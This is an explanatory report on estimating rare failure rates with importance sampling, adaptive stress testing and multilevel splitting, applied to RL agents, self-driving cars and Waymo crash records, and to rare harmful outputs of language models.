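The split is the best one only if the rest fail once in a million, and the test can't confirm that. By the rule of three, 12,700 clean trials show only that the rest fail less than once in about 4,200 cases, so the overall failure rate could be more than twice the one calculated above. A tester with no other evidence would need about 300,000 clean trials to show that the rest add less than 10% to the rate, plus about 900 trials on the critical states. That is less than a third of the trials that random testing needs, but far more than a sixtieth.

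Now let the rest fail once in 10,000.

| Failure rate in the rest | Overall failure rate | Trials for 10% error, random testing | Trials for 10% error, best split | Share of the best split on critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.01 in 10,000 | 990,000 | 16,500 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.00 in 10,000 | 500,000 | 265,000 | 3% |

The critical states now account for only half of the failures. If the tester runs 16,500 trials on them alone, the estimate will be about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate, with an apparent relative standard error of 2.3%. More trials on critical states would shrink the apparent error but would not bring the estimate closer to the true rate. A tester who kept the earlier split, with 12,700 trials on the other states, would still have a 28% chance of seeing no failure there and reporting half the true rate.

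The best split for the new rates needs 265,000 trials, which cuts the total by less than half. Aiming a test at critical states greatly reduces the number of trials only when the other states are so safe that they add little to the risk, despite being far more common.

### Learning from weaker agents

In most real systems, nobody has labelled the critical states, and failures are too rare for the tester to learn where they occur by watching the system. Uesato and colleagues instead learned where failures occur from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent.

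They tested agents on two tasks, driving a car in the TORCS simulator and keeping a simulated humanoid on its feet. The tester controlled only the start of each episode, choosing the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose. Hitting a wall or falling counted as a failure. After training on slightly fewer than 300,000 episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it for as many episodes as it trained on would produce fewer than three falls on average, far too few to learn which poses are dangerous.

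The same agent had fallen much more often earlier in training, and the researchers used their existing records from that period to train a *failure predictor*, a neural network that estimates f(x), the chance of failure from a given start. The network also takes as input the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so it can make predictions for the finished agent. It only needs to estimate the relative risk of different starts, because overestimating every f(x) by the same factor leaves the proposal P(x)√f(x) unchanged once its probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

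To find a failure, the method draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this with new draws until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, it draws starting conditions at random, runs each with probability √f(x), and weights the failures to correct for the uneven selection.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
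| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Typical reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The figures for estimating the failure rate are the number of episodes it took for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

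The predictor saved much less when estimating the failure rate than when finding a failure, because an estimate must also include failures from starts that look fairly safe. Training the predictor also took time, which reduced the time saved. With training included, it found failures 27 times faster in driving and 61 times faster with the humanoid.

A simpler method, rerunning the starting poses that had caused failures during training, took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure with the humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five agents, presumably because that agent had learned to handle those poses.

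Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. After random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the tester could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the tester could pick a version that failed less than a third as often as the one random testing would select. Simply choosing the latest version would not have given the most reliable one, because failure rates went up and down during training, probably because the agent saw too few failures to learn from them.

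The results are strong evidence for the method on these two tasks, because Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 5 million random episodes of driving and 20 million with the humanoid. They argue that the estimates were reliable enough to show that the predictor has good *coverage*, meaning that the proposal reaches all the ways the agent can fail. They could make this argument only because they had the true rates for comparison, and a tester who needs the predictor can't run enough random episodes to measure those rates.

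The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same ways as its earlier versions. If a late stage of training introduces a new weakness, the old records contain no examples of it. It helps that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, so it is less likely to neglect a dangerous start. For the humanoid, the researchers also designed the network to give higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data.

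### Changing the odds at every step

Other methods also change what happens during an episode, such as the sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements at each step. The weight of an episode is then the product of the weights at all its steps, which can quickly become very large. If the weight is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight of the whole episode is about 13,800. If the tester changes the odds at only ten of those steps, it is about 2.6.

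Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give a formula for the ideal change when each disturbance completely determines the next state:

ideal probability of a disturbance = natural probability × (chance of failure after it / chance of failure before it)

If the chance of failure is the same after every possible disturbance, the tester should leave the odds of each disturbance as they are. The ideal proposal therefore changes the odds mainly in states where the next disturbance affects whether the system fails. These are similar to the critical states an attacker would target. The chances of failure are unknown, so the method has to learn them or adjust the proposal by trial and error. It trains several proposals at once because a single one may cover only one kind of failure.

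### Estimates that are too low and look precise

Importance sampling is most dangerous when the proposal distribution covers one kind of failure well but rarely samples another. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that the estimated failure rate can then be far too low even though its measured error is small.

The proof uses a system that fails when a random quantity is very high or very low. For example, a drone might crash in any sideways gust stronger than four standard deviations from the left or three from the right. Gusts follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The tester knows only about the danger from the left, and draws gusts from the same distribution shifted to centre on the left-hand limit.

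Half of the tester's 10,000 trials end in a crash, and the weighted estimate is about 3.2 crashes per 100,000 gusts, with a measured relative standard error of about 2%. The true rate is 138 per 100,000, or 44 times higher. The estimate is too low because almost all the risk comes from gusts from the right, and the tester's proposal produces a dangerous one only about once in 800 billion draws. Random testing would have been much better, since 10,000 ordinary gusts would have caused about 14 crashes and given the rate to within about 27%.

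The estimate is still unbiased. About one such test in 80 million would include a dangerous gust from the right, and that gust's weight would be so large that the estimated probability of a crash would be around 100,000, even though a real probability can't exceed 1. These rare, extremely high estimates balance the low estimates from almost all the other tests. The true relative standard error is about two million per cent, but the tester calculates it from the trials run, which almost never include the gusts that make it so large.

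Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, describe more generally what happens when the proposal is poor and the trials are too few. The tester either sees no failures or estimates only the probability of a smaller set of failures that the proposal happens to reach. In the drone test, that set is the crashes caused by gusts from the left.

This is a practical problem even in two dimensions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* describes a test problem with three separate failure regions, where an existing method easily misses the third.

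That 2025 paper avoids the problem by drawing cases from a wider range, so some land far from the known failures. On a similar problem, *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that two earlier methods gave biased failure rates, and that the bias tended to grow with rarer failures and fewer trials.

How many trials would be enough? Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a well-known answer of roughly e^D, where

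D = average of ln( P(x | failure) / Q(x) )

Here P(x | failure) is the probability of case x among the failures that occur in use, and the average is over those failures. D measures how far the proposal is from the ideal one. For random testing, e^D is 1/p.

The estimate that e^D trials are enough depends on the logarithm of the ratio being fairly similar for most failures, and a common kind of failure that the proposal rarely draws breaks that condition. Suppose cases A and B always lead to failure, and each accounts for half of all failures. The proposal draws A almost every time and B once in a million. The ratio of a case's share of failures to its chance of being drawn is then 0.5 for A and 500,000 for B, which makes e^D only 500. After 500 trials, though, the tester will almost certainly have seen no B and will report half the true failure rate.

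Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) found the exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. For nearly all the failures that occur in use, the number of trials has to be large compared with the ratio itself. In this example, that means many times 500,000 trials. A tester can't check this condition without knowing about B.

### Safeguards and their limits

A common check is the *effective sample size*, which tells the tester how evenly the weights are spread:

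effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

When computed from the failing trials alone, the effective sample size equals the number of failures if all the weights are equal, and is close to one if a single failure dominates. A low value is a clear warning, but a high value is much less informative because failures that the test never reached don't enter the sum. The drone test has about 5,000 crashes and an effective sample size of about 1,800, which looks good but doesn't rule out missed failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which uses altered language models as proposals, makes the same point about its own method. It splits the variance into one part due to the scarcity of failures in the test and another due to uneven weights, and warns that a limited sample measures the second part least reliably when coverage is worst.

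Mixing in ordinary cases gives more protection. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed drawing a share λ of the trials as they occur in use and the rest from the aimed proposal. Calling the aimed proposal Q₀, the mixture is

Q(x) = λ P(x) + (1 − λ) Q₀(x)

Because Q(x) is never less than λP(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ. For rare failures, the variance is also at most about 1/λ times that of random testing with the same number of trials. Hesterberg generally used a λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

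Mixing in a small share of ordinary cases as insurance gives up little of the gain in accuracy. In one of Hesterberg's examples, which estimates a probability of 1%, a purely aimed proposal reduced the squared error about 36-fold compared with random testing. The reduction was 33-fold with 10% ordinary cases and 19-fold with 50%.

But a mixture limits the damage from a missed failure without making the tester much more likely to find it. If 1,000 of the drone's 10,000 gusts are ordinary, they will cause 1.35 crashes from the right on average and have a 26% chance of causing none. The tester would then still report a rate 44 times too low. If the drone crashed from the right only once in a million gusts, the ordinary trials would almost never reveal this failure.

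The rule of three puts an upper limit on the rate of failures outside the region that the test aims at. If m ordinary trials show no such failures, their rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. The tester can add this to the upper limit of the aimed estimate. For the drone, 1,000 ordinary gusts with no crash caused by a gust from the right would add 300 per 100,000. That is far more than the estimate of 3.2, but it raises the upper limit enough to include the true rate of 138. To reduce the extra term to one in a million, the tester needs 3 million ordinary trials, as in random testing, or some other reason to believe that no further kinds of failure exist.

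Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside the aimed one. If the random test finds at least several failures, the tester uses its result, and otherwise uses the aimed one. At worst this takes twice as much testing as the random test alone. In the drone test, 10,000 random gusts would have caused about 14 crashes, enough to expose the error. Analysis by Beh and colleagues suggests that random testing may also converge faster than aimed testing when both have enough trials, which is another reason to prefer its result. But when failures are so rare that the random test finds none, the tester has to rely on the aimed estimate and can check it only weakly, using the rule of three.

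Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, along with some harmless cases, and then estimate the probability that a case falls in that region. If the classifier is poor, the bound is too high but still valid. The guarantee that no failure lies outside the region depends on the assumption that raising an input never turns a failure into a success. If the drone's input is the strength of the gust from the left, with gusts from the right as negative numbers, the assumption is false, because raising the input from a severe gust from the right to calm air prevents a crash. The tester could treat the two directions as separate inputs, but would first have to suspect that gusts from the right are dangerous.

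## How are self-driving cars tested for rare crashes?

Drivers in the United States crash about once every 530,000 miles (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). Measuring such a rate to within 10% by random testing takes about 100 crashes, or 53 million miles, and developers would have to repeat the test for every new version of the software. They therefore do much of their testing in simulators, where they can also control the pedestrians and the other cars.

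Corso and colleagues' three tasks were to find any failure, to find the most likely failure, and to estimate the total failure probability. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, point out that doing the third task also accomplishes the other two, because a tester who estimates the failure probability finds failures along the way and knows how likely each one is. Finding a failure, even the most likely one, doesn't give the total probability, but many of the tools for testing cars began as searches for a single failure.

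### Searching for the likeliest crash

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely failure. The agent controls the car's surroundings, while the car's software stays fixed. At each step the agent picks a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading, and the car reacts. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator returns only the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred, so the agent needs no access to the car's software.

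Corso and colleagues give the agent a reward of ln p(x | s) for each disturbance x in state s, where p(x | s) is the disturbance's probability in the real environment. If time runs out without a failure, the agent receives a large penalty. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so less likely disturbances lower the score more. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the highest-scoring sequence that ends in a crash is also the most likely one.

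Suppose three mild disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, together cause a crash, and so does one extreme disturbance with a probability of 0.0001. The three mild ones reduce the agent's reward by 6.9 in total and the extreme one reduces it by 9.2, so the agent learns to use the mild ones. The penalty for not causing a crash has to be larger than either reduction. If it were only 5, the agent would get the most reward by not disturbing the car.

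*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes an early use of the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. The search found several kinds of near-collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. They also compared ACAS X with the older system, TCAS, and the results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars. Agents that used deep neural networks searched more efficiently than a tree search and found crashes that were more likely to occur.

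An agent that learns only whether the car crashed gets little guidance before it causes its first crash. Testers often add a bonus for a small *miss distance*, the closest the car came to the pedestrian or other vehicle. Some also penalise the simulated drivers for breaking traffic laws, because testers learn little about the car from a crash with someone who drives straight at it. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) combines the search with states that human experts consider critical.

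These searches tend to settle on one kind of failure because the score has a single best answer. Once the agent has found a likely crash, it scores better by repeating it than by exploring less likely ones. This matters when the likeliest crash doesn't make up most of the risk, which may often be the case. Suppose the likeliest crash sequence has a probability of one in a million, and 1,000 different sequences have a probability of one in ten million each. Those 1,000 sequences together cause 99% of the crashes, but a perfect search would return only the likeliest one.

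### The curse of rarity

If a car almost never crashes, finding even one crash by trial and error can be too hard. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the *curse of rarity* in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. A neural network learns from averages over large batches of data, so if nearly all the data come from safe driving, noise hides the little information about danger.

The problem gets worse as cars improve, because a car that crashes a tenth as often gives a tenth as many crashes per mile to learn from. This scarcity affects the car's training as well as the tester's. According to Liu and Feng, common cases in safety-critical recognition tasks often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual remedies for unbalanced data work only up to about a thousand to one.

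They also prove a theorem about how much the safe data get in the way. Split the data into uncritical cases, A, and critical cases, B. Each case contributes an amount Y to the *gradient*, the direction in which training adjusts the network, and training uses the average of Y over a batch. The theorem requires that uncritical cases contribute nothing on average:

E[Y × 1_A] = 0

Here 1_A equals 1 for an uncritical case and 0 for a critical one. Training can then set the contributions of all the uncritical cases to zero without changing the expected gradient, and the variance can only fall or stay the same. If Y² also has the same average in critical cases as in the data as a whole, then

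variance with all cases ≥ (variance with critical cases only) / P(B)

where P(B) is the share of cases that are critical. If that share is one in 1,000, the uncritical cases make the variance at least 1,000 times larger. (Liu and Feng say that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. Making critical cases ten times rarer makes the variance about ten times larger.)

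The condition follows from a strict definition of a critical state. Feng and colleagues call a state uncritical if every action available to the surrounding cars leads to the same expected outcome. In such a state, training may make braking more likely after one drive and less likely after the next, purely by chance. These adjustments cancel out on average, because all actions have the same expected outcome and the actions' probabilities must add up to one. They rarely cancel out within a single batch, however, which adds noise to training.

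The assumption about Y² is harder to defend. Leaving out uncritical cases reduces the variance only by removing their noise, so it would not reduce it if those cases contributed exactly zero every time. Liu and Feng expect this noise to be about as large as that of critical cases mainly at the start of training, when the network's weights are still random. The factor of 1/P(B) may therefore overstate the benefit later in training, but the start is also when ordinary training gets stuck.

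### Deleting the uneventful steps

Feng and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called *dense deep reinforcement learning*. They delete the uncritical states from each simulated drive and join the critical ones together. They leave out drives that have no critical states.

In their first experiment, the researchers searched for failures by having a network control the eight cars nearest to a self-driving car over 400 metres of three-lane highway. Every tenth of a second, each of the eight could change lanes to the left or right or choose one of 31 accelerations. The network earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. To decide which states were critical, they used a deliberately broad estimate of the chance of a crash within about a second.

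This rule removed 80.5% of the drives entirely and 99.3% of all steps. Trained on the remaining 0.7% of steps, the network learned to cause crashes. A network trained with the same algorithm on all the data made no progress from the start.

One of the crashes shows why it helps to delete the uncritical states and join the critical ones. A car cut in ahead of the self-driving car and made it brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes from behind and caused the crash. There were 28 uncritical steps between the two moves. In ordinary training, the credit for the crash has to pass back through all 28, and the network's estimate at each one is mostly noise. Deleting those steps lets the credit pass directly from the second move to the first.

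### Traffic that is dangerous at the right moments

Feng and colleagues used importance sampling to measure how often a self-driving car crashes. The surrounding cars drive as they would in ordinary traffic, except that at critical moments the one that poses the greatest danger may make a dangerous move. A neural network learns how likely that move should be in each situation.

They derived the network's reward from the variance of the weighted crash rate. Let P(x) be the probability of a drive x in ordinary traffic, q(x) its probability in the traffic that the network is learning to produce, and b(x) its probability in the traffic that supplies the training data. A drive without a crash earns nothing, and a drive with a crash earns

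r(x) = −[P(x) / q(x)] × [P(x) / b(x)]

Penalising crashes trains the traffic to cause the most heavily penalised ones more often in the final test. The network doesn't control b, so it can't reduce the penalty by making the training drives safer. It can only raise q(x) for those crashes, which also reduces their weights, P(x)/q(x).

This works only if b stays fixed. If the network produces its own training data, b equals q, and the network can avoid large penalties if it stops producing the crashes that are hard to evaluate. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the finished test underestimated the crash rate, even though crashes had become much more frequent during training. The tester in the drone example had the same problem, producing many crashes from one side and none from the other. In the version that worked, the training traffic made the dangerous move with a constant probability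 of 1% and otherwise behaved normally.

On 400 metres of two-lane highway, the trained traffic needed about 91,000 tests to measure the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues also ran many more tests than this to compare the two directly. The car crashed in 0.00321 of drives in the trained traffic and in 0.000000158 of drives in ordinary traffic, a difference of about 20,300 times. The two figures agree once each crash in the trained traffic gets its importance weight, which has to average about 1/20,300:

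0.00321 × (1 / 20,300) ≈ 0.000000158

The trained traffic made crashes 20,300 times more common but reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of only 2,100, because some crashes had much larger weights than others. The 91,000 tests would include about 290 crashes, while 190 million ordinary tests would include about 30, so ten weighted crashes provided about as much information as one ordinary crash.

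| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

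These counts don't seem to include the simulated driving used to train the network, which ran on 500 processor cores. But a developer could train the network once and use it to test several cars. When Feng and colleagues tested a second car model in the same traffic without retraining the network, they still needed only about a thousandth as many tests.

The direct comparison is good evidence that the weighting worked, but its precision depends on the number of crashes, and the 234 million drives in ordinary traffic contained only about 37. That gives a standard error of about 16%. A kind of crash that made up 2% of those would have occurred less than once on average, so the comparison could not have shown whether the trained traffic covered it.

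### A real car among virtual ones

For the last two rows of the table, Feng and colleagues drove a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. The tracks were otherwise empty, but the simulator sent the car the positions of virtual vehicles by radio, and the car braked and steered as if they were there. Since the highway tests reached the stated precision in 156 runs, at least 16% of them must have ended in a crash, which would have wrecked about 25 cars in real traffic.

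These results warrant more caution than the simulated ones. The researchers estimated that their usual traffic model would have required around 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group, so they used a simpler one. The reductions of 160,000 and 180,000 times therefore apply to this simpler traffic. Because the car received information about the other vehicles by radio, the tests covered its planning and physical response, but not its ability to detect vehicles with its own cameras and sensors.

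### Covering more than one kind of crash

In the trained traffic, a criticality rule determines when to intervene. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* describes a method that instead learns when to intervene from the simulation. A neural network takes the current state and outputs a distribution over disturbances for the next step. The method keeps a set of simulated runs, gradually replaces them with runs that are closer to likely failures, and trains the network to imitate the whole set. The training heavily penalises the network for giving a low probability to any kind of failure in the set, which pushes it to cover them all.

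The researchers compared the new method with three others on four simulated systems, using 50,000 runs per estimate. One system was a pendulum that could fall to the left or the right. The cross-entropy method, a standard way to fit a proposal distribution, learned to push the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates of the failure rate were 54% too low on average, compared with 4% for the new method. Because the cross-entropy estimates varied by only about 5 percentage points, repeating the test would have made a tester more confident in a wrong answer.

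In another test, a car approached a pedestrian at a crosswalk and failed in about 59 of every million runs. The method could change the pedestrian's movements and the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed, and it learned to slow the pedestrian down in front of the car. Its estimates of the failure rate were off by 9% on average, compared with 28% for random testing and 22% for the cross-entropy method. In a test with a simulated fighter jet that had to pull up before hitting the ground, the method learned to distort the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, without being given any information that this moment was critical.

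The two reference values each came from 10 million random runs, which produced about 590 crashes for the crosswalk and 200 falls for the pendulum. The reference values therefore have standard errors of about 4% and 7%, so differences of a few per cent between them and the new method's estimates could be due to chance.

*Multilevel splitting* avoids importance weights by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose a car passes within two metres of a pedestrian in a tenth of runs. The tester keeps those runs, varies them slightly, and finds that the car passes within one metre in a tenth of the new ones. If it takes six such stages to reach a collision, its probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Corso and colleagues note that researchers have used this method on driving software with many simulation parameters. However, the method depends on near misses leading towards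 collisions. If the car fails because it doesn't recognise a pedestrian in a grey coat, near misses with other pedestrians may lead the search in the wrong direction.

### When the stand-in drives too carefully

To label states as critical before testing a car, the tester has to predict what the car will do, often by using a simple driving model as a stand-in. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) simulated overtaking on a highway, with test traffic built around a stand-in that drove more cautiously than the car under test. Situations that were harmless for the stand-in but dangerous for the car hardly ever came up, and the estimated crash rate failed to converge to the true one.

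Yang and colleagues then replaced the single stand-in with an equal mixture of three, whose driving styles were normal, aggressive and conservative. This solved the problem for all three cars they tested and required 27 to 36 times fewer tests than ordinary traffic. They used another 35,000 to 49,000 tests to adjust the shares of the three stand-ins to match each car, which increased the reduction to 43 to 46 times.

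One of the three cars was identical to one of the stand-ins, and the method correctly gave that stand-in 95% of the weight. A new commercial car won't have an exact copy among the tester's stand-ins. Yang and colleagues' proof that the learning method converges assumes that the stand-ins together identify every critical state of the car under test. If all the stand-ins fail to identify a critical state, adjusting their weights can't help.

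Feng and colleagues' theory has the same requirement. They say other criticality measures would also work as long as the states identified include all the truly critical ones. If their own measure missed the states that lead to half of all crashes, those crashes would occur in the trained traffic only about as often as in ordinary traffic. The chance of seeing even one of them in 91,000 tests would be about 0.7%, so the tester would almost certainly report half the true crash rate.

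A tester could reduce this risk by lowering the threshold for calling a state critical. The extra states make training noisier and the test longer, but including a harmless state is a much less serious mistake than leaving out a deadly one.

### The traffic in the simulator

Even with perfect labels, the result depends on P(x), the probability of each drive in ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues based P(x) on real driving recorded in two University of Michigan research programmes. They say tests in this simulated traffic can represent a car's safety in the real world, but their experiments only compare the trained traffic with ordinary traffic in the same simulator. If the simulator models real drivers inaccurately, both results will have the same error and still agree.

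If sudden cut-ins at short range cause all of a car's crashes and are twice as common on real roads as in the simulator, the test will report half the true crash rate. Running more tests will make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. Such errors are hard to avoid because the most dangerous manoeuvres are also rare in the recordings used to build the traffic model, so the curse of rarity affects the model as well as the car.

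The simulator also leaves out much of what a car meets on the road. One scheme divides driving conditions into six layers, and Feng and colleagues say their study mainly covers two of them, moving objects and the shape of the road. The other layers include weather, traffic rules and temporary changes such as roadworks. The researchers suggest adding more layers by collecting more data, which seems feasible for rain but much harder for unusual events that nobody thought to record.

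### What 271 million miles can measure

Records of driving on public roads don't depend on a traffic model or a list of critical states. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published the largest such record of any company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had, regardless of fault, with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

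| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed, crash at an intersection | 241 | 12 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed, single vehicle | 54 | 0 | −100% |
| Airbag deployed, front-to-rear crash | 57 | 34 | −41% |
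| Airbag deployed, secondary crash | 30 | 19 | Not significant |
| Airbag deployed, head-on crash | 13 | 9 | Not significant |

The difference in injury crashes is so large that errors in the comparison are unlikely to explain it. One possible error is in the human figure, which Waymo raises because it assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 700, and Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer.

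The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies have to report crashes but not mileage.

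Mileage gives a less exact estimate for serious-injury crashes. Waymo's cars had three in 271 million miles, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which is low enough to show that the cars are safer than human drivers on these roads. But the rate is still uncertain by a factor of 14, so the record can't show whether a software update has doubled or halved it. The record also spans several years, in which Waymo has presumably changed its software many times.

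For rarer crashes, even comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers becomes difficult. If a kind of crash happens once in 100 million miles, Waymo's cars would be expected to have had fewer than three so far. If it happens once in a billion miles, there is a 76% chance that it hasn't happened yet. One such crash could still do more harm than many minor ones if, for example, it involved a full bus.

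The record also provides little evidence about conditions in which the cars have seldom driven. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where higher speeds make crashes more severe.

Injury figures also leave out dangerous mistakes that hurt nobody. If several driverless cars entered a closed construction zone on the same day and all left without hitting anyone, the injury figures would not change. Feng and colleagues' simulator would probably not reveal the problem either, since it mainly covers other vehicles and the shape of the road. Unlike human drivers, cars in a fleet can all run the same software, so a situation that confuses one car may confuse every other car that meets it that day. Waymo's confidence intervals don't allow for this because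 they treat crashes as independent.

Road data could still help with the rarest crashes indirectly, by testing the simulator. A developer could use the simulator to predict how many airbag crashes at intersections and how many front-to-rear crashes the fleet should have, then compare the predictions with the actual counts of 12 and 34. If the simulator were wrong by a factor of five about crashes at intersections, its estimates for rarer crashes would be untrustworthy too. Good agreement, however, would not prove that it is right about a crash that happens once in a billion miles.

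## How are rare harmful outputs of language models measured?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next.

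Even a tiny chance of a harmful answer matters when a model has enough users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If one answer in a million were harmful, ChatGPT would give about 2,500 harmful answers a day, yet a test of 10,000 prompts would have a 99% chance of finding none.

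A harmful answer can be rare because users seldom send the prompt that leads to it, or because the model seldom gives that answer when they do. The failure rate accounts for both. It is the sum, over all prompts x, of the probability that x comes up in use multiplied by r(x), the probability that the model's answer to x is harmful.

Suppose two models each give a harmful answer once in a million uses. Model A always gives one for one prompt in a million and never for any other. Model B has the same one-in-a-million chance on every prompt. A tester who tries 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each has a 63% chance of seeing model B fail but a 0.1% chance of seeing model A fail, because the 1,000 prompts almost certainly don't include the bad one. With a million different prompts, tried once each, the chance is 63% for both models. An attacker who finds model A's bad prompt can get a harmful answer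 every time, but would have to ask model B about a million times to get one.

### Rare prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied only rare prompts. They had the model always pick its most likely next token, so r(x) was either 0 or 1. They made each prompt by stringing together 21 to 34 random tokens from sources such as Spanish text and Python code, then estimated how often the model's next token would be a particular one, chosen as a harmless stand-in for a harmful answer.

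The models had only one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could run them on 4.3 billion random prompts to find the true probabilities. They chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. In that many runs, random sampling has at best a 48% chance of producing the target even once, and for the rarest targets the chance is about one in 15,000.

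Two methods use importance sampling. The first estimates how much each possible token in the prompt would raise the target's score, and draws the helpful tokens more often. It chooses each token independently, so it can miss combinations, for example if the target becomes likely only when the last two tokens are the same. The second changes the prompt one token at a time, in a random walk that favours prompts with a high score for the target. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

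Both methods give an estimate of zero unless they find a prompt that produces the target. Finding one can be practically impossible even when the probability is easy to calculate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody has a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen number, but all the numbers are about equally likely, so the probability of each is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

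Another method, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), needs no search. It records the model's *activations*, its internal numbers, just before the model scores the possible next tokens. It splits each prompt's activations into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial cases that would produce the target. It is accurate if the two parts vary independently, but the split guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. In the tests, both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat random sampling.

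### Guessing too high or too low

That ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. For a true probability t and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton used

score = t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, one ten times too low scores 6.7, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. Many of the estimates were zero, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

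Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer who needs such a method doesn't have the true probabilities. Their score stays finite when the estimate is zero, and it lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also tested a new method, GA-AMLS, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations, using the same chain of ever closer near misses as in car testing.

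When over- and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS did better than all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better than GA-AMLS when underestimates counted much more, because QLD's errors were mostly overestimates. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough would probably prefer overestimates. But QLD's were largest for the rarest tokens, so they could lead a developer to spend money preventing failures that would practically never happen.

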